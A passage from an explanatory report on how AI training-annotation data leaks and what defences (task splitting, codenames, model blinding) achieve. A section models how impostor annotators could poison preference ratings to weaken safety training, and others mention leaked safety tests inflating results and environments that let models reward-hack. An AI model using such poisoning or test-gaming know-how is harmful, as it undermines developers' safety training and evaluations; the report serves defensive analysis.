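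The hardest tasks are getting more expensive to make. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo spoke to an expert who could devise three or four linguistics tasks a week that defeated OpenAI's o3, but who found it much harder the next year with GPT-5. By then, the tasks that defeated o3 had presumably lost most of their value to OpenAI. New tasks that defeat the best model take more of an expert's time, so an archive of them costs more to replace than an older archive did.

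### Preference data and test questions

Preference data is probably the least attractive material to steal. A competitor could train a reward model on another developer's comparisons to copy its preferences, but it would need a large number of them, and Gunjal and her colleagues note that reward models trained this way tend to pick up superficial preferences, such as favoring long answers. Comparisons also become outdated quickly, because both answers usually come from one version of one model, and a different model makes different mistakes. An annotator can make a new comparison in minutes, and Anthropic published more than 160,000 for free in 2022.

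Leaked test questions harm their owner more than they help anyone else. A competitor can train on them and get an inflated score, which may impress customers for a while. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that some Chinese data companies sell packs of questions from the same sources as well-known tests to raise the scores of buyers' models. The owner of the leaked questions has to pay for a new test and can no longer compare its next model with its earlier ones. Unlike a project list, a hard question can stay useful for as long as models fail it, so even an old leak can do damage.

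### A hypothetical valuation

A competitor with a choice between using leaked data and making its own should value the leak at roughly:

V = C × u × a

Here *C* is what it would cost a competitor to make the same material, *u* is the share of the material the competitor can use, and *a* is the share of its value that remains given its age.

Sometimes little of the leaked material is usable. In the worst orders that Huxiu describes, subcontractors label the first 5 percent carefully and pad out the rest. OpenAI stopped using a popular programming test, SWE-bench Verified, after a check found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks examined. A leading vendor's files should be better, but much of the work will still suit only the model it was made for.

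The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that an expert earning $100 an hour spends two hours on each rubric, that a competitor can use 40 percent of the material it gets, and that the material's value halves every six months for a competitor as advanced as the original developer.

| Hypothetical leak | Cost to replace | Value left after ageing | Worth to the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rubrics from a worker's screenshots, a month old | $4,000 | 89% | $1,400 |
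| 10,000 rubrics from a vendor's storage, a month old | $2 million | 89% | $710,000 |
| The same 10,000 after a year | $2 million | 25% | $200,000 |
| The same 10,000 after a year, for a competitor that is a year behind | $2 million | 100% | $800,000 |
| 10,000 rubrics, a month old, if AI can draft them and an expert needs only 12 minutes to check each | $200,000 | 89% | $71,000 |

A large archive is worth hundreds of times as much as a few screenshots, but its value also depends on how much it would cost to replace. If AI models can draft good rubrics, as the HealthBench experiment suggests they can in medicine, a fresh archive loses nine tenths of its value.

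The formula leaves out the time a competitor saves, which may be worth more to it than the money. It also leaves out legal risk. A company with American customers would be foolish to risk a trade secret suit to save $710,000, but one that American courts can't easily reach might take the chance.

### What a competitor can get without a leak

Buying data legally is the simplest substitute for using leaked material. Vendors offer some standardised datasets to several buyers, and these may save Chinese labs time when they test training methods, according to Forbes reporting summarised by EconoTimes. EconoTimes also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes that Surge sold reinforcement learning environments to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If SemiAnalysis is right, this is the best available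 sign that a vendor's work can help a competitor catch up. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the government should use existing law to stop such sales. Doing so would make stolen data more valuable to the labs that lost their supplier.

The size of this trade is uncertain. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the Forbes estimate of $500 million a year came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who were relaying figures from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Huxiu puts the entire Chinese budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million, so at least one estimate is wrong unless they count different things. The newsletter also says that Mercor got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, while Mercor's chief executive says it was less than 1 percent.

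The AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited several Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found that they preferred to build their own reinforcement learning data rather than buy it, according to a summary of his essay in *Lambert* (bayesiansapien, 2026).

Some alternatives to leaked material are free. Together AI, a cloud computing company, has published 258,000 records of AI agents attempting programming tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model that it trained on them solved 59.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a test that OpenAI later stopped using. The quality of free material varies, though. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi made public had information in the files' change history that could let a model cheat instead of learning the task.

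A competitor can also copy the results of annotators' work without doing that work itself, through distillation, because a model's answers reflect the rubrics and corrections used to train it. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of this in February 2026, citing about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said one of the three, DeepSeek, had used Claude to grade answers against rubrics, as the judge does in rubric training.

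The 16 million exchanges would have cost $320,000 at an average of two cents each, which is a guess, or $1.6 million at ten cents. These totals are in the same range as the gang's price for Mercor's files, and for that money the copier chooses the subjects, sees what it is getting and learns from a current model.

Distilling competitors' models seems to be widespread. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* describes an investigation of more than 300 documents that found Chinese developers distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry says many American companies have also distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

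Distillation can't reveal a private test or an unannounced product, and it can't teach a skill that the copied model lacks. Experts write many of their tasks because the best model still fails them, and fresh tasks of this kind, with good answers, are the hardest material to replace. Access to American models may also get harder, which would give labs that can no longer distil more reason to look at stolen files. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US government and American developers are clamping down on methods that Chinese companies have long relied on.

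### What attackers could do with it

Attackers can use leaked files to impersonate people. They don't need to train a model, so the quality of a rubric matters less to them. A request to a vendor's support desk is more convincing if it mentions the right project, manager and ticket number, and the gang's samples from Mercor included what looked like internal tickets and Slack messages. The Mythos incident, if Bloomberg's account is right, also depended on knowledge of a company's habits.

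Someone with stolen identity documents and a recorded interview might pass a vendor's checks and join a project under the victim's name. Mercor has said there is no evidence that anyone has used its experts' data fraudulently, according to the security news site teiss. But a passport can stay valid for ten years, so someone could still misuse the data years after that statement.

Safety guidelines show where a chatbot should stop answering, so someone who wants a forbidden answer could word the request to seem permitted. This advantage is modest, because anyone with an account can find the same boundary by trial and error. A red-teamer's record of a working attack is much more dangerous, but only until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

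Attackers could also get onto a project and tamper with the feedback. Leaked guidelines would help them to give false ratings that look plausible enough to pass quality checks. How much damage they could do depends on their share of the ratings. If honest annotators prefer the safer of two answers with probability *p*, and a fraction *q* of the ratings come from attackers who deliberately choose the opposite, the safer answer wins with probability:

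p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If honest raters prefer the safer of two answers 90 percent of the time and attackers reverse that preference, a large project where attackers supply 5 percent of the ratings will still favour the safer answer 86 percent of the time. On a specialised project where three of ten physicians are impostors who rate as much as everyone else, that figure drops to 66 percent. In the usual reward model formula, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from 2.2 without attackers to about 0.7 on the specialised project, so training pushes the main model towards the safer answer much less strongly. These numbers are hypothetical, but small expert projects are easier to corrupt than large ones, and they often cover the most sensitive subjects. Having several people rate the same answer and investigating persistent disagreement would catch a lone impostor fairly easily, but would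 work less well against three who agree with one another.

Leaked safety tests could do harm even if no attacker uses them. If someone posts the questions online and a developer collects them in its web training data, the next model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer. The developer may then release the model because of a nearly meaningless result.

### What would settle the question

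No public evidence shows that any rival developer has trained on leaked annotation data or changed its plans because of it. As with the files that Scale left open, that doesn't rule out the possibility. Chinese developers' known uses of American work involve purchases and distillation.

The value of leaked material is easier to measure than its use. AI companies that buy data already run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a supplier's data and compare the results. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers blacklist suppliers whose data fails this test. An American developer could run the same test on its own archives by training an open Chinese model on tasks that are six months, one year and two years old and seeing how much each set helps. The results would replace the invented ageing figures in the table with measured ones. Developers have little commercial reason to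 publish such results, but a government considering paying to protect vendors could reasonably ask for them first.

To detect use of leaked files, a vendor could plant harmless oddities in them, such as an invented abbreviation that the rubric for a question about ibuprofen rewards. If a competitor's model later used the abbreviation, the file had probably reached the model's training data. The vendor would need a different oddity for each client, or it couldn't tell whether a competitor that was also a client had used a stolen copy or the one it bought.

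Investigators might also establish whether anyone bought the Mercor files and for how much. Even a confirmed sale would not by itself show that the rubrics were valuable, since the buyer might have wanted the passports instead.

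## Splitting tasks, using codenames and hiding which model is being rated

A developer can limit the damage any one annotator could do by keeping that person's share of the work small and hard to interpret, if a few leaked tasks are worth little to a competitor and a full archive is worth a lot. Developers and vendors split the work among many people (task fragmentation), give projects meaningless names, and hide which model wrote an answer (model blinding). Splitting can be very effective at limiting leaks by individual workers, but it suits images and recordings better than chatbot conversations. Codenames and blinding are easier to see through. Keeping annotators uninformed also has drawbacks, including some for the developer.

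### How the measures work

Suppose a developer orders 10,000 rubrics about drug interactions. The vendor can split the order in several ways:

- It can give each annotator a few dozen of the questions, so that nobody sees the whole set.
- It can divide the stages, so that one person writes the question about ibuprofen, another writes the ideal answer, and a physician who sees both writes the rubric.
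- It can cut a single item, such as a long conversation or a recording, into pieces and send each piece to a different person.

Work is split in the first way by default in any large workforce. Splitting single items requires special software, and researchers have studied this method most.

A codename replaces the client's name wherever a worker might see it, including the task list, the guidelines and the chat channel. The vendor also has to remove logos and links, and the developer has to keep the model from giving its own name. Some vendors hide their own identity too. Dzieza (2023) found in *AI Is a Lot of Work* that most workers on the annotation site Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it. Scale told him that it used a separate name because its clients wanted confidentiality.

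Blinding usually happens in a preference comparison, and a typical system would work like this:

1. The developer's server sends the same question to two models, perhaps the current version and its planned successor.
2. Software removes model names and version numbers from the answers.
3. The software picks at random which answer to show on the left, and records the choice where the annotator can't see it.
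4. The annotator picks the better answer.
5. The server looks up which model wrote that answer and credits it with the win.

Developers would have good reason to hide which model is being rated even if they had no secrets to protect, because a rater who knows that one answer comes from a famous company, or from the newest version, may judge it more kindly. Randomizing the order of the answers corrects for a different bias. If raters choose the left-hand answer 55 percent of the time when two answers are equally good, a new version that always appears on the left will seem better than an equally good old one. With random placement, each wins half the time. Because blinding already makes the ratings fairer, any secrecy it provides takes the developer almost no extra effort.

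### Experiments with splitting

Much of the research on splitting tasks is older than today's chatbots and grew out of services that sent people's photographs and recordings to anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks. One such service let blind people photograph a medicine bottle and ask a stranger to read the label, which often had the patient's name on it.

*Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) measured how willing crowd workers were to pass on what they saw. The researchers posted a task that asked workers to type out the text in an image. Under another name, they posted a second task that sent workers to the first and asked them to bring back what they found. Each task paid 5 cents. 62.1 percent of workers brought back the details when the image was an obviously fake credit card,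 and 32.8 percent did when it was a photograph of a card that looked real. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), by the same researchers, again found roughly a third of workers willing to attack another task.

Annotators on a developer's project are probably less willing to copy something for money than the people in the experiments, since many have signed an NDA under their own names and could lose a steady income. But the experiments make it hard to assume that only a few unusually dishonest people would do it.

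Lasecki and colleagues discuss splitting tasks as one defence. It helps when the pieces of an item are harmful only in combination. For example, a ZIP code alone is little help in identifying someone, but a ZIP code, sex and date of birth together are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans.

Kajino, Baba and Kashima (2014), in *Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing*, tested how small the pieces should be. They used 500 photographs of people doing ten activities, such as fishing, cooking or playing the guitar. The aim was for workers to mark where the heads were without learning what the people were doing. The researchers cut the photographs, each about 500 pixels across, into squares and repeated the test with squares from 50 to 300 pixels wide. Neighbouring squares overlapped by half, so that a head on the edge of one would usually appear whole in another.

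To measure the leak, they showed other workers the pieces that contained heads and asked them to choose the activity from a list of ten. They then calculated:

L = average over all pieces *I* of KL( p(S | I) ‖ p(S) )

Here p(S | I) is the distribution of workers' guesses about the activity *S* after they see piece *I*, and p(S) is the distribution of guesses over all the pieces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. If workers guess the same way whatever they see, L is zero and the pieces reveal nothing. A confident wrong guess raises L as much as a confident right one. The researchers intended this, because a false belief about someone can also harm that person.

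Workers found heads about equally well at all square sizes above 100 pixels, except in one test that a careless worker spoiled. L kept rising as the squares grew. A requester could therefore use fairly small squares to reveal less about the activity without losing much accuracy.

Kajino and colleagues conclude that splitting works when a worker can do the task from a small part of an item but would need most of it to learn the secret. A worker can transcribe a few seconds of a recorded meeting without hearing the rest, but rating a chatbot's answer usually requires more of the conversation. If a user mentions blood pressure tablets in the first message and asks about ibuprofen in the ninth, a rater who sees only the ninth message will think "yes" is a good answer. Agent tasks are even harder to split because the files and simulated software have to work together.

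Splitting a task into small pieces may not protect users' personal details, because a single sentence can contain both a user's name and their illness.

In *CrowdMask* (2017), Kaur, Gordon and colleagues tried to solve this by having workers black out private details before anyone did the main task. The first workers see tiny pieces of an image and mark anything that looks private. The system covers what they mark and shows somewhat larger pieces to new workers, who can recognise bigger things, such as a face. By the time anyone sees a large piece, most of the private parts should be covered.

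The researchers tested the idea with 4,134 workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers who saw a whole face could pick out a different photograph of the same person from a line-up of six about 60 percent of the time. Those who saw one of three pieces of the face succeeded 13 percent of the time, and those who saw one of sixteen pieces succeeded 7.9 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time, so the pieces gave no useful help. In the main test, the system covered 94.8 percent of the private regions of the images, compared with 62 percent when workers saw pieces of only one size.

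The filtering also covered too much. Only 38.2 percent of what it covered was private, partly because it could hide only whole segments. In a small test with three of the covered images, 90 percent of workers could still answer the original question. At the pay the researchers used, filtering one image cost $3.25, and they thought $1 was possible. Even $1 per conversation would be expensive for a developer that wants reviewers to read hundreds of thousands of user chats. A language model could now do much of the covering far more cheaply, though it would also miss some details.

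### How much splitting helps against colluding workers

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that workers who share their pieces could put the original back together. The risk is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a project has 1,000 workers, 20 of whom secretly pool everything they see. If the vendor gives each item whole to one worker chosen at random, the 20 see 2 percent of the items. If it cuts each item into three parts and gives them to three different workers at random, the chance that the group gets all three is:

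C(20, 3) / C(1000, 3) = 1,140 / 166,167,000 ≈ 0.000007

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. On a project with 100,000 items, the group would see on average 2,000 complete items if the items were not split, and fewer than one if they were.

Kajino and colleagues use a stricter test, in which colluders succeed if they get any two parts of an item. With *N* workers, *J* colluders and *n* parts, the chance is:

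1 − C(N−J, n)/C(N, n) − J × C(N−J, n−1)/C(N, n)

For the same project, this is about 0.11 percent, or about 113 of 100,000 items. The table shows how the results change as the group grows. The last row uses the share of Mechanical Turk workers who copied the real-looking credit card and assumes they all passed material to the same buyer.

| Colluders among 1,000 workers | Uncut items they see | Cut items of which they get at least two parts | Cut items they get whole |
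|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.11% | 0.0007% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.10% |
| 328 | 32.8% | 25% | 3.5% |

Splitting items is extremely effective against a small group but much less effective against a buyer who can recruit a third of the workforce. It also doesn't reduce how much text the group sees. Twenty workers still see 2 percent of the text on average, but in fragments of about 6 percent of the items. If a fragment is useful by itself, as a hard question usually is, splitting gains the vendor very little.

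The calculation assumes that each part goes to only one worker. Developers often want several judgments of each part, because people disagree and make mistakes. If three workers see each part, the chance that 20 colluders together hold a whole item rises roughly 26-fold, to about 0.018 percent. Lasecki and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between quality and risk. In an example that weighted them equally, the best number of workers per task was 11, but the right number for a real project would depend on how damaging a leak would be.

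It also assumes that colluders can't choose their tasks. On Mechanical Turk, workers pick from a list, so a group could look for parts of the same item. In theory, a platform that assigns every part itself can distribute the parts with no loss of privacy. If workers choose freely, it can guarantee only that the loss stays below a limit. If the platform and the workers each have some choice, the loss is smaller than under free choice and doesn't grow with the number of tasks, even if workers collude.

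A vendor can also try to keep suspected colluders apart. The method in *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) uses workers' answers to estimate how likely each pair is to be colluding, then assigns sensitive tasks based on those estimates. This would be difficult on a chatbot project because honest raters who follow the same guidelines should also give similar answers.

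None of these defences works against the vendor's project managers, who can see all the parts, or against someone who breaks into the vendor's storage.

### Material that everyone needs

A vendor can divide tasks but has to give the same guidelines to everyone on a project. If each of 1,000 workers leaks them with a probability of 0.001, independently of the others, the formula for leaks from several vendors also gives the chance of at least one leak here:

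1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

The probability of 0.001 is invented, and real leaks probably aren't independent. If one grievance moves several people to leak at once, leaks will cluster, and the chance of at least one will be lower than 63 percent for the same average rate. Even so, a vendor running a large project should expect its guidelines to get out sooner or later. For a project with only 100 workers, the same calculation gives a chance of about 10 percent.

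Giving each worker only the relevant pages of the instructions is difficult because it's hard to predict which pages they will need. Dzieza worked on a project labelling clothing in photographs, for which the instructions ran to 43 printed pages. Workers had to label shoes but not flippers, costumes but not armour, and the reflection of a shirt as well as the shirt. A photograph could contain any of these, so each worker needed the full instructions.

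It is more practical to leave out what the work doesn't require, such as the launch date and the names of people at the developer. Most guidelines are of little use to a competitor, so a developer can probably tolerate a leak of what remains.

### How well codenames work

Codenames keep many annotators from knowing whom they work for. Dzieza spoke to more than two dozen annotators and found project names such as Crab Generation, Woodland Gyro and Pillbox Bratwurst. "You can learn nothing about what you're working on from these names," he told an interviewer for Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*. He added that the tasks were often too small for workers to guess their purpose. One man in Nairobi spent 36 hours straight labelling elbows, knees and heads in pictures of crowds without knowing why.

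But annotators who wanted to know the client often found out. A woman in Texas, whom Dzieza calls Anna, worked on a chatbot codenamed Dolphin and later discovered that it was Google DeepMind's Sparrow. When she asked it about its purpose, its reply described it as an AI assistant and linked to DeepMind's website. Several other annotators identified their client by asking the model for its company's terms of service. Some found a brand name in the instructions and looked it up. Another worker's instructions were nearly identical to OpenAI's, which suggested that he had been helping to train ChatGPT. Scale's contractors later told Business Insider that its clients were easy to guess.

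A developer can tell a model not to identify itself to raters. This removes the easiest way for them to find out which model it is, but it also changes the behaviour they are rating. That would be awkward on a project that checks whether the model is honest about what it is.

A client's name is also hard to keep secret because, like the guidelines, it is the same for every worker. Anna shared a Slack channel with 1,500 people. If each of them had a 0.1 percent chance of working out the name and posting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 78 percent.

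Codenames still have some use. They make an overheard remark or a line on someone's CV less informative, and they may stop a casual outsider from connecting two projects for the same client, if the vendor doesn't reuse them. They won't stop a journalist or competitor who can ask a few annotators what the chatbot calls itself. They also don't help if the vendor leaves the project's files open, as Scale did with Project Xylophone.

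Hiding the client's name may also protect a less valuable secret than the data itself. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, an excerpt from New York Magazine's 2026 report on Mercor, describes a worker called Katya, who joined a project where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading checklists. She wasn't told whose AI it was for. The same people apparently wrote all three parts, so each of them had complete sets that a competitor could train on without knowing who had ordered them.

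### Recognising a model by its writing

A model's writing style may identify it even if it never states its name. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. They also trained and tested classifiers on altered versions of the answers, and on answers from four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

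| What the classifier saw | Correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the five chatbots | 97.1% | 20% |
| The same, paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 20% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% | 20% |
| The same, with only the formatting left | 73.1% | 20% |
| The same, summarised by another model | 58.1% | 20% |
| Answers from four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |

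The result for shuffled words shows that much of the difference lies in vocabulary. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly", and Claude with "based on the text". A simple program using only single words and pairs of words got 85.5 percent right. The first word or word fragment alone was enough to get about 50 percent right. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites other research with similar findings and looks for such signatures in models that handle images as well as text.

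A developer can't easily disguise a model's style without spoiling the ratings. Having another model paraphrase every answer barely helps, and annotators then judge the other model's wording. Summaries hide more, but they might omit a warning about ibuprofen that the rater is supposed to look for. Removing bold type and lists does less harm, but when Sun and colleagues told four open models to write in plain text, a classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote an answer fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 percent.

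These figures probably overstate what an annotator could do. The researchers didn't test people, and they trained the classifier on thousands of labelled examples from every model it had to identify. An unreleased model has no public examples to train on. When the researchers left Grok out of the training and then showed the classifier Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8 percent of them to ChatGPT. Someone using such a tool on a secret model could easily name the wrong company.

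But a new model may write much like its predecessor. Style seems to come largely from post-training data. Accuracy at telling two different open models apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent after researchers trained both on the same ChatGPT conversations. A developer that reuses much of its post-training data will probably pass on some of its old model's habits, and an annotator who uses that model every day might recognise them.

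Blinding probably hides which version of a model is being rated better than it hides which company made it. The classifier had much more trouble telling apart different sizes of Qwen2.5 than different companies' chatbots, and for two of the sizes it was right only 63.1 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. But successive versions may differ in training as well as size, and the classifier was right 96.8 percent of the time when distinguishing a Qwen model that had been through post-training from one that had not. A developer usually has more reason to hide that a new version is in testing than to hide its own name, so imperfect blinding may protect the more important secret, although it can't keep a regular rater from noticing that the answers have suddenly improved.

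### The costs of keeping annotators uninformed

Annotators judge worse when they lack context, but the best-known example doesn't isolate that effect. Google removed the context from a set of Reddit posts and had workers in India label the emotion in each. Surge AI later had people familiar with American internet culture check the labels, and they found that 30 percent were wrong, including "annoyance" for "hell yeah my brother". Some of those mistakes probably came from missing context and others from unfamiliarity with American culture. Surge also sells more careful labelling, so it had an interest in finding many errors. Nobody has published a test in which the same annotators rate the same chatbot answers with and without knowing what the answers are for.

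Withholding a project's purpose may also make its guidelines longer. Annotators who don't know why reflections count as clothes need a separate rule for a photograph of a dress, which they could otherwise work out themselves. Dzieza attributes the long manuals mainly to engineers who keep discovering new exceptions, so a sentence of explanation wouldn't have replaced all 43 pages, but it might have made a few unnecessary. Longer guidelines also reveal more if they leak.

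Secrecy also harms annotators, who can't meaningfully agree to help with something without knowing what it is. Privacy International's *Data labellers build AI in secret* describes workers "sworn to secrecy" about tasks they don't understand. Some of the people Dzieza describes had to upload photographs of their own faces, first blank, then grinning, then in a motorcycle helmet, without knowing what the pictures were for. Scale's customers included the US military, and most Remotasks workers didn't know that they worked for Scale. Dzieza doesn't show that any of them worked on a military project, but a worker who objected to such work would have had no way to avoid it. Katya at least knew that she was training a chatbot to do writing like her own, but she didn't know which company it was for, so she couldn't decide whether she was willing to do it for them.

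Annotators who don't know what they are working on are also less able to report a problem. For example, an annotator's guidelines might give full marks to an answer that recommends ibuprofen without any warning. That could be a dangerous mistake in a product that millions of people use, or a deliberately bad example for testing the automatic judge. An annotator who sees only that task can't tell which, and doesn't know which company to alert. The developer may see this as an advantage, since annotators have less to take to a reporter, but it also loses an early warning from the people most likely to notice the mistake.

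A developer can keep most of the protection while telling raters more. It can show them the whole conversation and explain what the product is for, while limiting how many conversations each person sees and withholding the version and release date. It can also tell annotators who it is on projects where they are likely to guess anyway. That would address Kinyua's complaint, but it could also make it easier for attackers to find out which vendor the developer uses.

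Telling workers more about what is sensitive might reduce leaks. In the credit card experiment, workers were about half as likely to hand over the details when the card looked real. Many people who will copy something that seems harmless refuse once they see that it could hurt someone, and a task with a nonsense name and no explanation seems harmless. But a clear warning would also show a determined thief what to take, and a third of the workers copied the real-looking card anyway, so a developer would still need to limit what each person can see.

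## Workers who share confidential tasks in online groups and chatbots

Annotators also pass on confidential material without meaning any harm. They post a picture in an online group to ask what it shows, or paste a task into a chatbot to finish it faster. Tighter file permissions don't stop this, because annotators have to see a task to do it. The best-documented case involved images taken by robot vacuum cleaners.

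### The Roomba pictures

In 2020 iRobot was teaching its Roomba J7 robot vacuum to recognise obstacles. Test versions with cameras drove around the homes of employees and volunteers and sent back pictures. iRobot passed about two million of them to Scale AI, which gave some to gig workers in Venezuela to label. The workers posted at least 15 of the pictures to private groups on Facebook and Discord. MIT Technology Review obtained screenshots and published the story in December 2022. One picture showed a woman on the toilet and another a boy of about eight lying on a hallway floor, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022).

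Eileen Guo, who reported the story, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers "weren't trying to violate anyone's privacy." They wanted help with odd shapes in homes very unlike those in Venezuela. The screenshot of the woman came with an instruction not to tag it because it was only there for context, so iRobot could have blurred her without losing any labels.

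The fifteen pictures, out of two million, are only the ones that reached a journalist, so workers may have shared more. Workers ask about the items they can't make sense of, so what they share isn't a random sample. On a chatbot project, this habit would expose the hardest tasks, which cost the most to replace.

iRobot confirmed that the pictures were its own. It said that the test robots carried stickers warning of video recording, that the people who ran them had signed agreements, and that it had told them to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robots' way. It ended its contract with Scale shortly after MIT Technology Review asked about the pictures. It also promised measures against another leak, but didn't tell Guo what they were. Scale said the workers had broken their agreements by sharing the images.

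Changing vendors probably wouldn't have solved the problem. HotHardware's *It Sucks When Your Robot Vac Records You On The Toilet* quotes Kevin Guo, head of the competing vendor Hive, who assumed that scattered workers would ask one another for help regardless of policy. He admitted, "we don't think we have the right controls in place given our workforce."

Nearly a dozen people who had tested iRobot's products later complained to MIT Technology Review. According to the magazine's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), several of them had signed an agreement that promised to bind vendors to "strict confidentiality" but never mentioned that people would look at the images. Scale's workers had agreed to confidentiality terms, so iRobot may technically have kept its promise.

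### Help groups and borrowed accounts

The Venezuelan workers had set up their groups to share advice about payments and about objects that were hard to label. For someone who labels pictures alone at home, such a group offers company as well as answers. A vendor that wants to close these groups would have to provide both in some other way.

Some groups trade in access to the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organiser claimed to hold verified accounts on Outlier, Scale's platform, registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. When a reporter joined under a Spanish name, a man with a Kenyan phone number asked for help setting up a Spanish account for him to use.

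People who buy an annotator's account see the tasks sent to it without having signed the NDA or passed the identity check. They probably want the wages rather than the secrets, and they have good reason to stay quiet. But the vendor no longer knows who has seen its client's material, and if a buyer leaks something, the vendor's records will show the original holder's name.

### How many workers use chatbots

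The first well-known estimate dates from June 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and collected 46 usable summaries from 44 people. To identify the ones written by a chatbot, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. The classifier was at least 97 percent accurate in tests.

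The classifier rated 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46 percent) as more likely than not to have been written by a chatbot, and 15 (33 percent) as at least 98 percent likely. Keystroke records supported the result. They showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier judged all five to be human-written.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The sample was very small, and summarising a short text is a nearly ideal task for a chatbot. The researchers also noticed that workers often copied the task's instructions, which matters more for secrecy than the percentages do.

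Rates in later studies vary widely by platform and task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keys people pressed with the length of their answers in three other studies.

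| Platform and date | People | Suspected of using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 (Veselovsky and colleagues) | 44 | 33–46% |
| Prolific, May–July 2025 (*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*) | 928 | about 9%, including other outsourced answers |
| Prolific, July–August 2025 (Xu and Malkin) | 50 | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 (Xu and Malkin) | 49 | 83.7% |

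The last figure may not describe 41 separate people. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some operators were running several accounts. None of the Prolific participants had such addresses.

Other sources give higher figures for Prolific-style research, partly because they measure something else. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers that they had used a chatbot for some of their survey answers, according to Stanford's business school, though people in that group may still answer most surveys unaided. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw signs of chatbots in up to 45 percent of submissions, including the answer "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the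 LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about chatbot use by crowdworkers, and nine of the researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

No published study measures how often workers use chatbots at vendors of expert work such as Mercor, or on any developer's confidential project. The rate there could be lower because the pay is better and a worker who is caught loses a steady income, or higher because the tasks are long and difficult. Many experts also write in a second language and may use a chatbot only to correct their English. A developer checking data quality might not mind this, but it is as bad for secrecy as having the chatbot do the whole task, because the worker has to paste in the whole text.

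### What happened at Scale and OpenAI

The best evidence from a real developer's project is Inc.'s June 2025 report on Bulba Experts, the Scale programme for Google that contributors flooded with spam. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays more of what former contractors told the magazine. One who had reviewed other people's work said Scale ran no background checks and didn't verify the degrees clients required. Scale once assigned 800 spammers to this reviewer's team. Some people Scale caught returned by hiding their location with a VPN, and staff received memos instructing them to refuse or remove contributors from entire countries, including Kenya and Venezuela.

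Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. That reply was about the quality of the work Google received. Scale didn't address how many unvetted people had already read Google's tasks, and removing their answers could not undo that exposure.

Scale also advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text from ChatGPT. If they pasted the entries into its public website, each check sent more of Google's project to another outside company. Such tools also miss a lot of ChatGPT's text. When Veselovsky and colleagues tested a different detector, GPTZero, on ten ChatGPT summaries, it caught six.

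Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts and helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs in September 2026 for using AI tools. It says that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for such use. The reported concern was AI-generated training data, not leaks.

### Where a pasted task goes

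Suppose a physician has drafted the rubric for the ibuprofen question and wants to improve the English. The text may travel as follows:

1. The physician pastes the question, the ideal answer and the rubric into a chatbot, using a personal account.
2. The chatbot company stores the conversation on its servers, where it also appears in the account's history.
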